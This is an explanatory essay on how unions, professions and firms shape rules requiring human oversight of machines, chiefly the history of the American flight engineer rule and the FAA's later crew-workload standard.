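# How professional and labor interests shape rules requiring human oversight of AI

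## Human-oversight rules and the interests behind them

A human-oversight rule keeps a person in a job that a machine could partly or wholly do. Such rules tend to arise when a machine takes over part of a task, an employer proposes to run the task with fewer or cheaper workers, and someone (a union, a professional body, a legislator, sometimes a rival firm) proposes that a human must stay. Supporters usually cite safety or fairness, but the rule also determines who keeps a job, who bears the cost and who takes the blame after an accident, so most people in the debate have something to gain or lose. Examples range from rules requiring a flight engineer, a third cockpit crew member on the large airliners of the 1940s, to the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence.

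### What it means to keep a human in the loop

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a survey of how the law treats people who work alongside algorithms, defines a human in the loop as an individual involved in a particular decision that an algorithm helps to make. The definition deliberately does not require the person to be effective. Other scholars require "meaningful" influence and would not count a clerk who approves whatever appears on the screen. The looser definition works better for studying rules, because lawmakers often put a person in place without checking that the person can do anything. A human-in-the-loop mandate is a law, regulation or contract term that requires a human to operate, approve or be able to override an automated system. Nominal oversight is a role that satisfies such a rule on paper while its holder lacks the time, information or authority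 to change the outcome.

Whether a system has a human in the loop depends on how its task is defined. Crootof and colleagues use the elevator as an example. If the task is only moving the car up and down, no human has been in the loop since elevator operators left, but if it includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in the loop.

Oversight also covers several different roles. An operator does part of the work by hand, like a pilot who flies the landing and leaves the cruise to the autopilot. An approver must agree before anything happens. A monitor watches the machine, which goes ahead unless the monitor objects (some writers call this being "on" the loop). Someone standing by to intervene may be doing something else until the machine fails, and must then work out what is happening before acting. Crootof and colleagues remark that people are good at coping with the unexpected, but not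 in the last milliseconds before a crash.

These differences affect employment as well as safety. Changing one verb in a regulation can remove most of the jobs it once protected, because an operator generally handles one machine, while one monitor may watch several and one person on standby might cover dozens.

### Four ways to write the mandate

The crudest oversight rule is the headcount rule, which sets how many people must be present regardless of what they do, such as two in a locomotive cab. It benefits the workers whose jobs it protects and their union, which keeps them as members. The railroad or airline pays the wages and passes on what it can to its customers. The firm that built the automation also loses, though less visibly, because its buyers cannot get the savings that would have justified the purchase. An inspector can enforce the rule by counting the people present. But the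 second person may have nothing useful to do, and critics call this featherbedding, meaning a requirement for more workers than the work needs.

A mandate can specify who the human overseer must be, such as a licensed physician or a certified engineer. This benefits people who already hold the credential and the schools that offer it. Customers pay higher prices, and other workers lose the chance to do the job. A qualification rule can therefore create conflict between groups of workers as well as between workers and management. When each group has its own union, the conflict becomes a jurisdictional dispute over whose members may do the work.

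Other rules specify a task or a power, requiring that someone review the decision or be able to stop the machine. The number of jobs this creates depends on how long each review takes. If reviewers must spend ten minutes on each of 6,000 decisions a week, the employer needs 1,000 hours of labor, or about 25 full-time posts. At ten seconds a decision, it needs less than half of one post. The employer bears the wage costs and the delay, while the public benefits only if reviewers have the time and information to catch mistakes.

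An employer that provides neither may still benefit from having an overseer to blame, so an oversight rule can harm the overseer. Crootof and colleagues describe the "liability sponge", a human who takes on legal and moral responsibility without any real ability to affect the result, and they report that American judges regularly assign liability for accidents involving robots to the human in the loop. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), an analysis of how such arrangements fail, likewise warns of "scapegoating" humans for failures that are often outside their control.

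An outcome rule leaves staffing open but requires a certain result, for instance that a new way of operating be at least as safe as the present one. Companies that can automate gain most from it, and their customers may share the savings. Workers whose jobs turn out to be unnecessary lose them. The public faces a less obvious risk, because serious accidents are rare and a regulator who accepted a mistaken safety case might need years of operation to find out.

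### Three theories of who gets the rule

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard account of why some interests organize and others don't. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that self-interested people in a large group will not act on a shared interest unless someone compels them or rewards each of them separately for taking part. Every member enjoys the result whether or not they helped, and one member's help makes almost no difference. This contradicted the common assumption among social scientists that people who share an interest will act on it together.

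Suppose a crew rule preserves 5,000 jobs that each pay $80,000 a year, and 200 million passengers cover the $400 million cost through their fares. Each passenger pays $2, too little for most to campaign against the rule, while crew members could lose their jobs without it. Economists call this concentrated benefits and diffuse costs.

Even a group of 5,000 workers is large enough that each would be tempted to let the others pay for the lobbying. Olson concluded that unions in most circumstances need some form of compulsory membership to survive, and that the political power of large organizations is a by-product of the other things they do. A union that already collects dues to bargain over wages can lobby on crew size at little extra cost. Scattered contract workers who check an AI system's output have no such organization, however much they know about its errors. Airlines are few enough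 to organize easily, so a fight over crew size can be well organized on both sides while passengers are left out.

George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) proposed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He applied this to occupations as well as industries. In his account, groups seldom ask for cash, because it would attract newcomers who would share it. They prefer limits on entry to their trade and on substitutes for it. For example, building unions used building codes to keep out labor-saving materials. A machine that replaces a worker is also a substitute, so a rule requiring that the worker stay fits his theory closely.

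Stigler's main example is state weight limits on trucks, which were taking freight from the railroads by the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to a 7,000-pound payload if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the train, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Across the 48 states, weight limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where rail hauls were long enough that trucks posed little threat to railroads, and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks. Road quality is a public concern because heavy trucks damage weak roads, so the limits reflected public as well as private interests.

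Stigler was less successful with licensing. He tried to use the size and urban concentration of eleven occupations to predict when states first licensed them, but more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, as he acknowledged. An anniversary essay in ProMarket, an economics publication, lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and cites the "as a rule" sentence as the main example. Still useful here is his secondary argument that an occupation serving the whole public meets no organized opposition when it seeks a license, while a small one employed by a single industry with few employers will struggle. By that reasoning, a rule that favors doctors should pass fairly quietly, but railroads should fight a rule on train crews because they would pay its whole cost.

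Neither theory accounts well for supporters who simply believe in the rule. Bruce Yandle included them in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition and consumer-protection agency. The title refers to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws shut their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists give the law its public justification, and both groups get what they want.

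Regulators are content as well, because a Sunday closing law is easy to administer. Yandle had gone into government expecting to teach regulators some economics and found that many of them already knew it. He concluded that they were trying to avoid mistakes, keep enforcement costs down, and not annoy legislators. He cites petrochemical plants that had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, although a plant-wide target would have achieved as much for far less money. A rule requiring a set number of human overseers appeals to regulators more than one requiring a set outcome because it, too, is easier to administer.

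The bootleggers-and-Baptists analogy fits flight crews imperfectly because it assumes that the people who profit from a rule are different from those who support it on principle. A pilot who argues for a second pilot may be protecting a salary, but also shares the risk of flying without one.

### Unions as a safety voice

That pilot's position suggests a different view of labor's role. People who do a dangerous job notice hazards that managers miss, but a worker may fear reprisal for reporting them alone. A union can pass on the report, protect the worker who made it and, if it has enough power, get the hazard fixed.

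American coal mining offers a reasonable test, since some mines have unions, others do not, and the government counts injuries at both. The United Mine Workers of America maintains safety committees at its mines. Committee members carry out their own inspections and accompany the federal inspectors, and under the union's main contract they could, in extreme cases, shut down a hazardous section. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, compared union and nonunion underground mines from 1993 to 2010, using records from more than 2,600 mines and adjusting for hours worked, mine size, mine age, productivity and other differences. Union mines had 29 to 83% fewer deaths and 14 to 32% fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures and amputations. (The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.)

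Union mines also reported about 35% more nontraumatic injuries, which Morantz attributes to differences in reporting. A nonunion miner may keep quiet about a bad back, but a death is hard to hide. If that is right, the union advantage should be largest for deaths, smaller for traumatic injuries, and absent or reversed for complaints that are easy to leave unreported, which is the order she found. Differences in reporting may also help explain why most studies of the 1970s and early 1980s found no benefit from unions, or even found union mines more dangerous, although Morantz thinks the benefit may also have been new, the result of years spent training committee members.

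Morantz's sample contains 353 deaths, only 75 of them at union mines, and the difference in deaths was no longer statistically significant after 2004. Morantz had no mine-level data on workers' age, experience or pay, so she could not rule out that differences in these biased the result. But she notes that dangerous mines are probably more likely to unionize, which would make the union effect look smaller than it is. Boal (2018), using data on about 500 early twentieth-century coal mines, also found that the union reduced fatalities, with little effect on how intensely miners worked.

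Together, these findings are fairly good evidence that a union can make dangerous work safer, but much weaker evidence for a headcount rule. The committees had access, training and the authority to stop work, and neither study measured the effect of adding a person to a crew.

### Motive and truth

The mine workers' union stood to gain if union mines looked safer, so outsiders had reason to check its claim that they were. But the union's interest could not settle the question, which depended on injury records and on how honestly people filled them in. Logicians call rejecting a claim because of what the speaker stands to gain a circumstantial ad hominem. Whether two pilots are safer than one, for example, does not depend on who pays the second pilot.

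The unsupported word of a party with a stake still deserves less than full credit, because that party will choose which accidents to discuss and which studies to fund. This applies equally to a manufacturer who says a second crew member is unnecessary and a union that says one is needed. But interested parties often know the most, since crews know what happens in the cab and manufacturers know how often their equipment fails. A regulator who refused to hear anyone with a stake would have few informed witnesses left. Disinterested witnesses can also be wrong, such as a Baptist who has nothing to gain from a closing law but misjudges its effects.

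A rule can also benefit both its backers and the public. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes the economist Sam Peltzman's point that even rules which improve health or safety on balance can restrict competition. He gives the example of new drugs, where large firms can manage the high cost of proving safety and effectiveness far better than small ones. Evidence that large firms profit from such a rule does not settle whether it makes drugs safer. Even if requiring a second person reduces risk, that alone does not justify the mandate, because a better alarm or a protected right to stop work may reduce risk further for the same money.

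## The flight engineer rule of 1948 and the fight for the third seat

From 1948 to 1965, American regulations required a flight engineer on every four-engine airliner with a maximum takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds. The regulations set the size of the cockpit crew but not who should fill the third seat, and two unions fought over that seat for more than a decade. Nick Komons, historian of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American air safety, told the story in the agency's staff magazine, *World* (1981). The FAA had recently approved a jet for two pilots over the objections of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest North American pilots' union, so Komons worked for one side of an ongoing dispute. *Flying the Line* (Hopkins, 1982) is a history that ALPA commissioned and published, though Hopkins, an academic, reports that nobody there interfered with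 it.

### From one pilot to two

Until 1931, federal rules required only one person in an airliner's cockpit, and most airlines flew much of their network with just one. In 1930 the Department of Commerce, which then regulated flying, prepared to require a copilot on all three-engine aircraft. It backed down after an executive at Colonial Airways objected that the airline's flights averaged about seven passengers and called a crew of four for so few people "an economic absurdity".

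It tried again a year later with a narrower rule. From October 1931 a scheduled flight needed a copilot if the aircraft could carry 15 or more passengers, if it weighed 15,000 pounds or more, or if the pilot flew five or more hours in a day in an aircraft with at least eight seats. Only the last condition concerned pilot fatigue. Few aircraft of the time met the size thresholds, but the Douglas DC-2, which came to dominate the early 1930s, weighed 18,000 pounds. Within a few years nearly every airliner had two pilots, though the rule had not changed.

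Some pilots disliked the addition of copilots. Hopkins recounts that in 1932, while ALPA's founder, Dave Behncke, was urging airlines to hire copilots for public safety, pilots at one western airline dismissed them as "half-baked kids".

Pan American Airways added a third crew member in 1933, a mechanic who could fix the aircraft and certify it as fit to fly, because it served parts of Latin America with few repair facilities. On its later Boeing flying boats, the engineer could reach the engines in flight. TWA, by contrast, added a flight engineer to its new Boeing Stratoliner in 1940 to reduce the pilots' workload by taking over some of their manual tasks, although the government had approved the aircraft for two pilots. This was some of the better evidence for the pilots' later case, since an airline that pays for a third person when no rule requires one presumably finds that person useful.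 TWA gave the job to mechanics. Hopkins says this was inadvertent and maintains that everybody knew a pilot could have done the job just as well.

### Counting dials

After the war, airlines brought larger four-engine aircraft onto domestic routes, and ALPA asked for a flight engineer on all of them. Its main evidence was a count of the instruments, levers, switches and other items that needed the crew's attention. The two-engine DC-3, the standard prewar airliner, had 188. The DC-4 had 343 and the DC-6 had 445, and Douglas had designed both cockpits for two people. Lockheed's Constellation had 629, but Lockheed had given 395 to a flight engineer with a separate panel, which left 234 for the pilots. By this measure, the two pilots of a DC-6 had almost twice as much to attend to as those of a Constellation.

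The count was a crude measure because it gave a switch that a pilot touched once per flight the same weight as a gauge that needed constant watching, and it didn't reflect how many items might need attention at once. The airlines replied that some of the new equipment, such as automatic carburetion, fuel-flow meters and instruments that showed engine power directly, added to the count but made flying easier.

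ALPA had an economic motive too. Hopkins concedes that "only a fool would deny" the union's worry about technological unemployment, since one of the new aircraft could do the work of several DC-3s. He counters that ALPA was run by senior captains who were in no danger of layoff, and that a third seat would bring in young military veterans who might compete with them. ALPA's bylaws, which barred flight engineers from membership, are stronger evidence in the union's favor, because they meant it was campaigning for jobs that could easily go to nonmembers, as they did at most airlines.

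Manufacturers also had a stake. Domestic airlines paid a third crew member on Constellation flights but not on DC-6 flights. Hopkins notes that this put Lockheed at a serious disadvantage, which a rule covering both aircraft would remove. At the hearing, the only airlines that supported a third crew member were TWA and Eastern, which had both already committed to the Constellation.

### The crashes of 1947

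A run of fatal accidents in the first half of 1947 gave the pilots an opportunity. Hopkins counts 145 deaths in three crashes within two weeks. He places the crashes in July, which must be too late, because President Truman appointed the Special Board of Inquiry into air safety on June 15. Its chairman was James Landis, who also headed the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), the agency that wrote air safety rules at the time. The board's five members included one from each of the opposing camps, H. B. Cox of ALPA and a vice president of the Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade group (Truman 1947, attached list).

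Landis recommended that the CAB consider an additional crew member on four-engine aircraft. But according to Komons, the lack of a flight engineer had not caused any of the accidents, directly or indirectly. Aviation Week (1947) reported that CAB investigators blamed one of them, the crash of a DC-4 at LaGuardia, on a gust lock, which holds an aircraft's control surfaces still while it is parked. A third person might conceivably have noticed that the lock was on. The investigation led instead to revised rules for aircraft design.

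ALPA found a better example that October, when a United DC-6 caught fire in flight and crashed near Bryce Canyon, Utah. Its pilots described the fire by radio before they died, and investigators traced it to the cabin heating system. In November another DC-6 caught fire in much the same way but landed safely, and the government grounded the type. ALPA argued at the CAB's hearings that someone with time to watch systems like the heater could have prevented the disaster. Hopkins writes that investigators wondered the same thing, but also that they found a design error, which a distracted pilot could make worse. A flight engineer might have caught the problem sooner, but the airlines returned the DC-6 to service after major modifications that fixed it regardless of who was in the cockpit.

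Politics also helped advance the rule. Landis had been noncommittal about a third crew member, and Behncke campaigned to have him dismissed. The airlines wanted Landis out for other reasons, including his stinginess with subsidies. In January 1948 Truman declined to reappoint him. Hopkins attributes the decision to mounting criticism, to which ALPA had contributed heavily, whereas Aviation Week (1948) attributed it to the influence of the Commerce and State Departments. The same issue reported that both ALPA and the airlines' association had dissented from parts of the inquiry's final report.

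### Eighty thousand pounds

In April 1948, the CAB adopted its rule requiring a flight engineer on every four-engine airliner above 80,000 pounds. A second clause, which Hopkins quotes, required one on four-engine aircraft between 30,000 and 80,000 pounds only if the Civil Aeronautics Administrator, who enforced the rules, found that the design or type of operation made an engineer necessary.

When the CAB reaffirmed the rule that October, it explained that pilots might at times have more duties than they could handle. A flight engineer could take over burdensome mechanical tasks while the pilots were flying on instruments, struggling with a bad radio connection or following complicated traffic instructions. This argument about workload is sensible, but an aircraft's weight doesn't measure workload, which depends on the cockpit's layout and what the crew must do at the busiest moments. A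 heavy aircraft with a well-planned cockpit can be easier to manage than a light one.

The 80,000-pound threshold also, oddly, exempted the DC-4 from the automatic requirement. That plane weighed 73,000 pounds and had been involved in most of the accidents that prompted the inquiry. Komons suspects that the CAB wanted to limit the cost to airlines. Of the three types above the threshold, the Constellation already had a flight engineer, and the Boeing 377 had not yet entered service, so Boeing could still change its cockpit. In practice, the rule added a third person to only one existing airliner, the DC-6. But an inspector could apply the rule by looking up an aircraft's weight, a merit that Yandle found regulators prize.

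American Airlines petitioned for an exemption, arguing that a flight engineer would have "nothing whatever" to do in a DC-6, which had no engineer's station. The company said the engineer would have to ride in the center jump seat, a spare folding seat behind the pilots, and would only get in the way. The airlines estimated that fitting proper stations to the DC-6 would cost $57 million.

The CAB refused, answering that an engineer could perform important duties even from the jump seat, partly by keeping watch. This argument has some merit, since a third person can look out for other aircraft and notice a warning light that two busy pilots have missed. But the rule's stated purpose was to relieve pilots of mechanical work, which an engineer who couldn't reach the controls could not do. The CAB was still requiring a third crew member, but for a different reason. Komons thinks it was being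 practical, because the new reason saved the airlines from rebuilding the cockpit.

### Two unions in one cockpit

The CAB let each airline decide what the engineer would do and whether to hire a pilot or a mechanic. Eight airlines, including American, Eastern and TWA, followed Pan American in using mechanics. Delta, Braniff, Capital and Northeast used pilots who also held a flight engineer's certificate, and United used both.

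Delta's executives chose pilots over mechanics for the third seat, though they did not think safety required a third pilot. They expected trouble if members of two trades shared a cockpit, and they saw that a mechanic would stay in the seat for life while younger pilots moved on to become captains. "We must never put a board on a man's head," Delta's president told his staff. At the airlines that put pilots in the third seat, everyone in the cockpit belonged to ALPA and worked under one contract.

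Elsewhere the engineers needed a union. Many first turned to ALPA, which had helped create their job, but ALPA refused them membership and set up a subordinate union for them instead. Most preferred to form their own. The American Federation of Labor, ALPA's national federation, urged ALPA to admit them directly. When ALPA refused again, the federation chartered the Flight Engineers' International Association (FEIA) in December 1948, and it became ALPA's rival.

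A long jurisdictional dispute followed. On three airlines, the right to represent the engineers changed hands seven times in ten years. Captains ordered engineers off the flight deck, and one pilot recalled chalk marks on a cockpit floor showing where each trade's territory began. In an interview, Delta captain Stewart Hopkins accused FEIA's leaders of using piles of manuals to make the job look more complicated than it was, so that nobody could fly without engineers. The pilots saw this as a threat to the captain's authority.

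In 1955 United decided to hire only qualified pilots as flight engineers. FEIA struck for 51 days, and United broke the strike by putting ALPA members in the engineers' seats. The federation at first sided with FEIA. After investigating, its officers helped negotiate an agreement that accepted United's right to require pilot training, provided that the company paid for its existing engineers to get it.

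In 1956 ALPA opened membership to anyone who worked as a member of the flight deck crew, and it resolved that none of the coming turbine-powered aircraft should fly unless a qualified pilot occupied every station. Komons links the timing to concern about pilots' jobs. One of the new Boeing 707s or DC-8s could do the work of three DC-7s or five DC-6s with no more pilots in the cockpit, and nobody knew whether traffic would grow fast enough to keep everyone employed. Hopkins traces the pilot requirement back to 1954, when ALPA's board first decided that the third crew member should hold a commercial pilot's license. By either date, ALPA was seeking the third crew member's job for its own members, whereas in 1948 it had only wanted someone to help them.

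### The safety case before a neutral board

The two unions' arguments were first examined thoroughly in a dispute at Eastern Air Lines, where both unions were threatening not to fly the new aircraft. Under the Railway Labor Act, which also covers airlines, the president can appoint an emergency board to investigate a dispute that threatens essential transportation and recommend terms, which nobody is obliged to accept. Emergency Board No. 120 heard the engineers' case, sitting for 27 days and collecting 3,877 pages of testimony and argument (Emergency Board, 1958). The Emergency Board's *PEB 121 Report* (1958) covers the pilots' side of the dispute, which the same three members heard.

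FEIA argued that a trained mechanic could spot developing faults and provide a kind of preventive maintenance that a pilot could not. It wanted everyone in the third seat to hold an airframe and engine license, which allows a mechanic to approve repairs. It also wanted Eastern to keep flight engineers on all its large aircraft even if the CAB repealed the 1948 rule.

ALPA answered that jets would give the crew less mechanical work and more flying work. Jets would fly faster and higher and require close coordination, and a third pilot could relieve the others or take over if one collapsed. The union also argued, probably correctly, that rivalry between pilots and flight engineers was itself a danger in the cockpit, though ALPA was a party to that rivalry.

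The board first reviewed the previous ten years, when some airlines had used pilots as flight engineers and others had used mechanics. It found the two arrangements equally satisfactory on piston aircraft. This finding weakens both unions' arguments, but it rested on the airlines' general experience, not on accident rates. Crashes were so rare that a modest difference in safety could have gone unnoticed. Eastern submitted figures showing that its two-engine aircraft, which carried no engineer, had fewer mechanical problems per hour flown than its larger aircraft. The board refused to treat this as proof because the larger aircraft worked their engines harder on long climbs.

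The details of the engineers' job weakened FEIA's case. Eastern's engineers watched for signs of trouble in flight and reported them to the captain and to mechanics on the ground. But the ground crews made the repairs and took responsibility for them, and no duty in the engineers' job description required a mechanic's license. The board concluded that FEIA's demands were "designed primarily to exclude pilot-qualified flight engineers".

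For jets, the board sided largely with ALPA and recommended that the third crew member be able to fly and land the aircraft in an emergency. A DC-8 would cruise at up to 40,000 feet and more than 500 miles per hour, burning 13,000 pounds of fuel an hour. Its designers had automated many of the engineer's old tasks and moved others to the pilots' panel. No American airline had yet flown a jet, so all of this was a forecast, and the board said it preferred too much caution to too little.

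The Air Force flew its large jet bombers, and the tanker version of the 707, without a flight engineer. The board took this as evidence that a jet did not need a mechanic. No party asked whether an airliner needed anyone in the third seat, though the evidence bore equally on that question. Both unions wanted the seat filled, the 1948 rule required it, and Eastern was officially neutral.

The board, which had no stake in the outcome, was also open about drawing a safety line partly to soften a layoff. It admitted that its reasoning might logically extend to turboprops, which have turbine engines that drive propellers. It left them out because they would fly not much faster or higher than the latest piston aircraft, and because Eastern's first 40 would provide jobs for 170 engineers with their existing qualifications. The board also proposed free pilot training for engineers and protection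 of their seniority.

### The fourth seat

American Airlines had already assigned the third seat on its jets to FEIA's mechanics, and its president, C. R. Smith, told the pilots that the flight engineer should not be "tossed out of his job". ALPA refused to accept this. A DC-8 cost more than $5 million, and an airline could not afford to leave a fleet of new jets on the ground, so American agreed to carry both a mechanic and a third pilot. Other airlines that employed mechanics did the same.

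The fourth crew member drew full pay to sit in an observer's seat with nothing meaningful to do, and airline people called this person the "featherbird". This was plainly featherbedding, but the 1948 rule required only three people. The airlines accepted the fourth by contract because a strike would have cost them more.

Pilots disagreed about ALPA's policy on the third crew member. *APA History*, published by the Allied Pilots Association, the union that American's pilots founded after they left ALPA in 1963, quotes an ALPA vice president who resigned in 1958. He supported the policy's aim but objected to how the union was carrying it out, and complained of "a certain amount of brainwashing and thought control". *APA History* also dismisses Eastern's four-person deal of January 1959 as a substandard settlement, which ALPA's leaders reached while American's pilots were still on strike for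 more. Even Clarence Sayen, the ALPA president who had to enforce the policy, had privately opposed it, according to a colleague cited in Hopkins.

The arrangement began to break down in January 1961. The National Mediation Board, which decides who may represent airline workers, ruled that all of United's cockpit crew belonged to a single group for bargaining. Pilots far outnumbered engineers, so FEIA could lose the right to represent engineers at other airlines if the board ruled the same way there. It struck seven airlines in February. The strike ended after about five days, when President Kennedy's administration set up a commission under Nathan Feinsinger, a law professor, to examine the dispute.

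Feinsinger's commission recommended a return to three people: a pilot, a copilot and a flight engineer with enough pilot training to help fly the aircraft in an emergency. Current engineers would have first claim on the third seat. During the transition, a limited number of them could serve in four-person crews without any pilot training, and the others would need only a modest amount. Every newly hired engineer would have to be qualified for employment as a pilot. The commission also proposed merging the two unions and giving severance pay to those who lost their places.

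TWA accepted these terms in full. FEIA agreed to use them as a basis for negotiation if the pilots would do the same. TWA's pilots had not accepted them when another strike threat led Kennedy to appoint Emergency Board 146. The Emergency Board (1962) reported that by then the airlines, both unions and the regulator agreed that three people could fly a jet safely. Airlines were still paying for a fourth crew member, but nobody defended the position as a safety measure. The remaining dispute was over "who shall be displaced" and what qualifications the third person should have.

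The board endorsed Feinsinger's proposals without reopening the safety questions, so its support adds little independent evidence for pilot-trained engineers. FEIA also wanted to cut the monthly maximum from 85 flying hours to 70 while raising pay, when it counted 65 or 70 TWA engineers on furlough. It justified this by pointing out that each engineer on a jet now moved far more passengers per hour. The board believed the main purpose was to create work for more engineers.

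FEIA lost after ALPA members crossed its picket lines and took the engineers' seats. According to Jerry Wood, an Eastern captain and ALPA officer, about 500 engineers walked out at Eastern and only 104 came back, some of whom trained as pilots at the company's expense and eventually retired as captains. Wood blames FEIA's leader for refusing every compromise. Komons reports that some students of the conflict blame the CAB, whose silence about training left the unions to fight it out. By the end, ALPA held the third seat on all but four American airlines, and the fourth seat was gone.

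In 1965 the FAA replaced the weight limit with a test of crew workload for new designs. But the current regulation, reproduced in Angle of Attack's *Flight Engineer Requirements*, still requires a flight engineer on any airplane above 80,000 pounds whose type certificate (the regulator's approval of its design) dates from before January 2, 1964.

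## Deciding crew size by workload, 1965 to 1980

The workload rule that the FAA adopted in April 1965 let manufacturers avoid a third crew member by designing aircraft that required less work from the crew. The dispute over crew size gradually shifted to how to measure workload, who should measure it, and who could observe the measurements.

Komons, in the second part of his history for the FAA (1981), gives two reasons for dropping the weight limit. It had been a bad way to choose a crew, and automation and better cockpit design now let pilots take over most of what the flight engineer had done. The manufacturers had an interest in the new rule too. While the FAA was considering it, the British Aircraft Corporation and Douglas had already asked for two-pilot approval of two new jets, the BAC-111 and the DC-9. Douglas had sent in photographs of its two-person cockpit in May 1963, as McLucas,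 Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, recount. (The three of them formed a task force that President Reagan appointed to review the FAA's crew decisions.)

### Functions, factors and the burden of proof

Section 25.1523 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Minimum flight crew* (2014), requires an aircraft's minimum crew to be "sufficient for safe operation", considering the workload on individual crew members, how easily each can reach and operate the necessary controls, and the kind of flying the FAA will authorize. Because workload is considered for each crew member, a copilot with time to spare does not make up for an overloaded captain.

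The criteria in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pt. 25, App. D* (2011) begin with six functions that every crew performs: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, operating and monitoring the engines and other systems, and making command decisions.

The FAA considers ten workload factors. Some concern the cockpit, such as whether pilots can easily reach the controls, notice a warning and tell from it what to do. Others concern the number, urgency and complexity of procedures, the monitoring of fuel, hydraulic and electrical systems en route, and communications and navigation work. The FAA also considers the "concentrated mental and physical effort" involved in normal flight and in diagnosing faults. It looks at duties that take someone away from their station, how far automatic systems can contain a failure without the crew's help, and emergencies that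 may lead to others. Where the operating rules require at least two pilots, it also considers what happens if one becomes incapacitated.

In June 2026, *Appendix D to Part 25* of the Code of Federal Regulations still opened with the same six functions, with no numerical values for any of them. An FAA evaluator has to consider mental effort, but the appendix does not state how to measure it or how much is too much.

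The manufacturer proposes a crew and has to show that it is sufficient, using flight tests, simulators, computer analysis or other methods. The FAA reviews those methods, often helps to develop them, and then accepts or rejects the design. If the FAA rejects it, the manufacturer can submit more evidence, redesign the cockpit or add a person. If the design meets the standards, the manufacturer is entitled to a type certificate. The FAA believed that it could prescribe tests of the proposed crew but could not make a manufacturer evaluate a different one. ALPA disagreed, pointing out that the Federal Aviation Act allowed any test the FAA's head thought reasonably necessary for safety. In ALPA's view, that included tests comparing a crew of two with a crew of three.

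ALPA claimed that three-pilot crews were safer, not that two-pilot crews were unsafe. Its president, J. J. O'Donnell, argued that a third pilot was valuable in the same way as the backups designers install for important aircraft systems, because two pilots could normally manage. Even if he was right, ALPA's main argument was irrelevant under the FAA's reading of the law, since a manufacturer could satisfy section 25.1523 by showing that two pilots were enough.

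### Time needed against time available

Douglas began using task and time-line analysis in 1975. *Use of Task Timeline Analysis to Assess Crew Workload*, by the Douglas engineers Stone, Gulick and Gabriel, traces the method to the time-and-motion studies that aimed to make factory workers more efficient. According to the paper, crew size mattered to Douglas's customers because an extra crew member added an estimated 4 to 5% to the direct cost of operating a commercial aircraft.

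The engineers first divide a flight into segments that begin and end with events, such as releasing the brakes or reaching 1,000 feet. The aircraft's performance and route determine how long each segment lasts, which gives the time available. Then they list everything each pilot must do in that segment, down to moving a hand to a switch. They assign a time to every action, using published tables, measurements in a cockpit mock-up, or video from real flights. The total is the time required, and the workload index is:

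(time required ÷ time available) × 100

Here is an example, with invented numbers, for a captain's last 12 minutes before landing.

| Segment | Time available | Time required | Workload index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent | 480 seconds | 144 seconds | 30 |
| Late change of runway | 60 seconds | 66 seconds | 110 |
| Final approach | 180 seconds | 78 seconds | 43 |
| All 12 minutes | 720 seconds | 288 seconds | 40 |

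The captain is busy 40% of the time on average, but the runway change requires 66 seconds of work in 60 seconds, so the captain will do something late or not at all. Suppose a new autopilot saves 36 seconds of turning knobs during the descent. The overall index falls from 40 to 35, so the new cockpit scores better than the old one, although the captain is just as overloaded during the runway change.

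Stone and colleagues recommend examining each segment separately to find such peaks. ALPA complained that the analysis of the DC-9-80, the aircraft at the center of the later dispute, had used an average index.

Mental work is harder to measure. If the captain in the example spends 90 seconds of the descent working out whether there is enough fuel to divert, the index stays at 30 because no hand moves. The DC-9-80 had a new digital flight guidance system, with an automatic throttle that worked in all phases of flight. The system required fewer observable tasks than the autopilot of the previous model, the DC-9-50, so Douglas concluded that the pilots' workload was lower. Two airline pilots who flew the DC-9-80 told the task force that the system reduced workload, but that they still had to monitor it. Douglas conceded that its method left out mental workload.

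The method also treats every pilot as average and assumes that pilots do one thing at a time. The second assumption makes the index overstate workload somewhat, since a pilot can listen to the radio while setting a switch. Douglas checked its task times against video of 122 tasks in flight and found a correlation of 0.81. That is good evidence that the engineers could predict how long a visible task takes, but it doesn't show how much work is too much. Stone and colleagues acknowledge that the industry had no agreed level for overload, so they compared a new cockpit with one already in airline service. For the DC-9-80 that was the DC-9-50, which also had two pilots, so the result depended on the older aircraft's workload being acceptable.

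### Article XX and the Boeing 737

The FAA approved the DC-9 and the BAC-111 for two pilots in 1965 without much controversy. In November 1966, however, ALPA adopted Article XX of its constitution and bylaws, which required three pilots on every turbine-powered airliner certificated from then on, except stretched versions of existing twin-engine jets. The immediate target was the Boeing 737. Article XX did not bind the FAA, which certificated the 737 for two pilots in December 1967. ALPA then won a third pilot on the 737s of several airlines, largely through labor arbitration, but by mid-1981 all but two airlines were flying the 737 with two pilots.

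Freeze (2022) gives a different account in *Aviation's Safeguard*, published in ALPA's magazine, writing that when the first 737s appeared Boeing "required a three-person crew" that included a flight engineer, partly because of ALPA's policy. The FAA record contradicts this. Komons reports, as do McLucas and colleagues, that the 737 was certified in 1967 for a minimum crew of two. Some early 737s did fly with three people, but arbitrators and union contracts required it, and the third person was another pilot. Freeze presents a requirement the union won through bargaining as Boeing's judgment about safety.

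Article XX was also a headcount rule, and it applied even to aircraft not yet designed, regardless of how much work their cockpits would involve. Better tests alone therefore probably would not have satisfied ALPA in 1966. By 1981 ALPA was more flexible, and told the task force that a third crew member might eventually become unnecessary if conditions such as crowded airspace improved.

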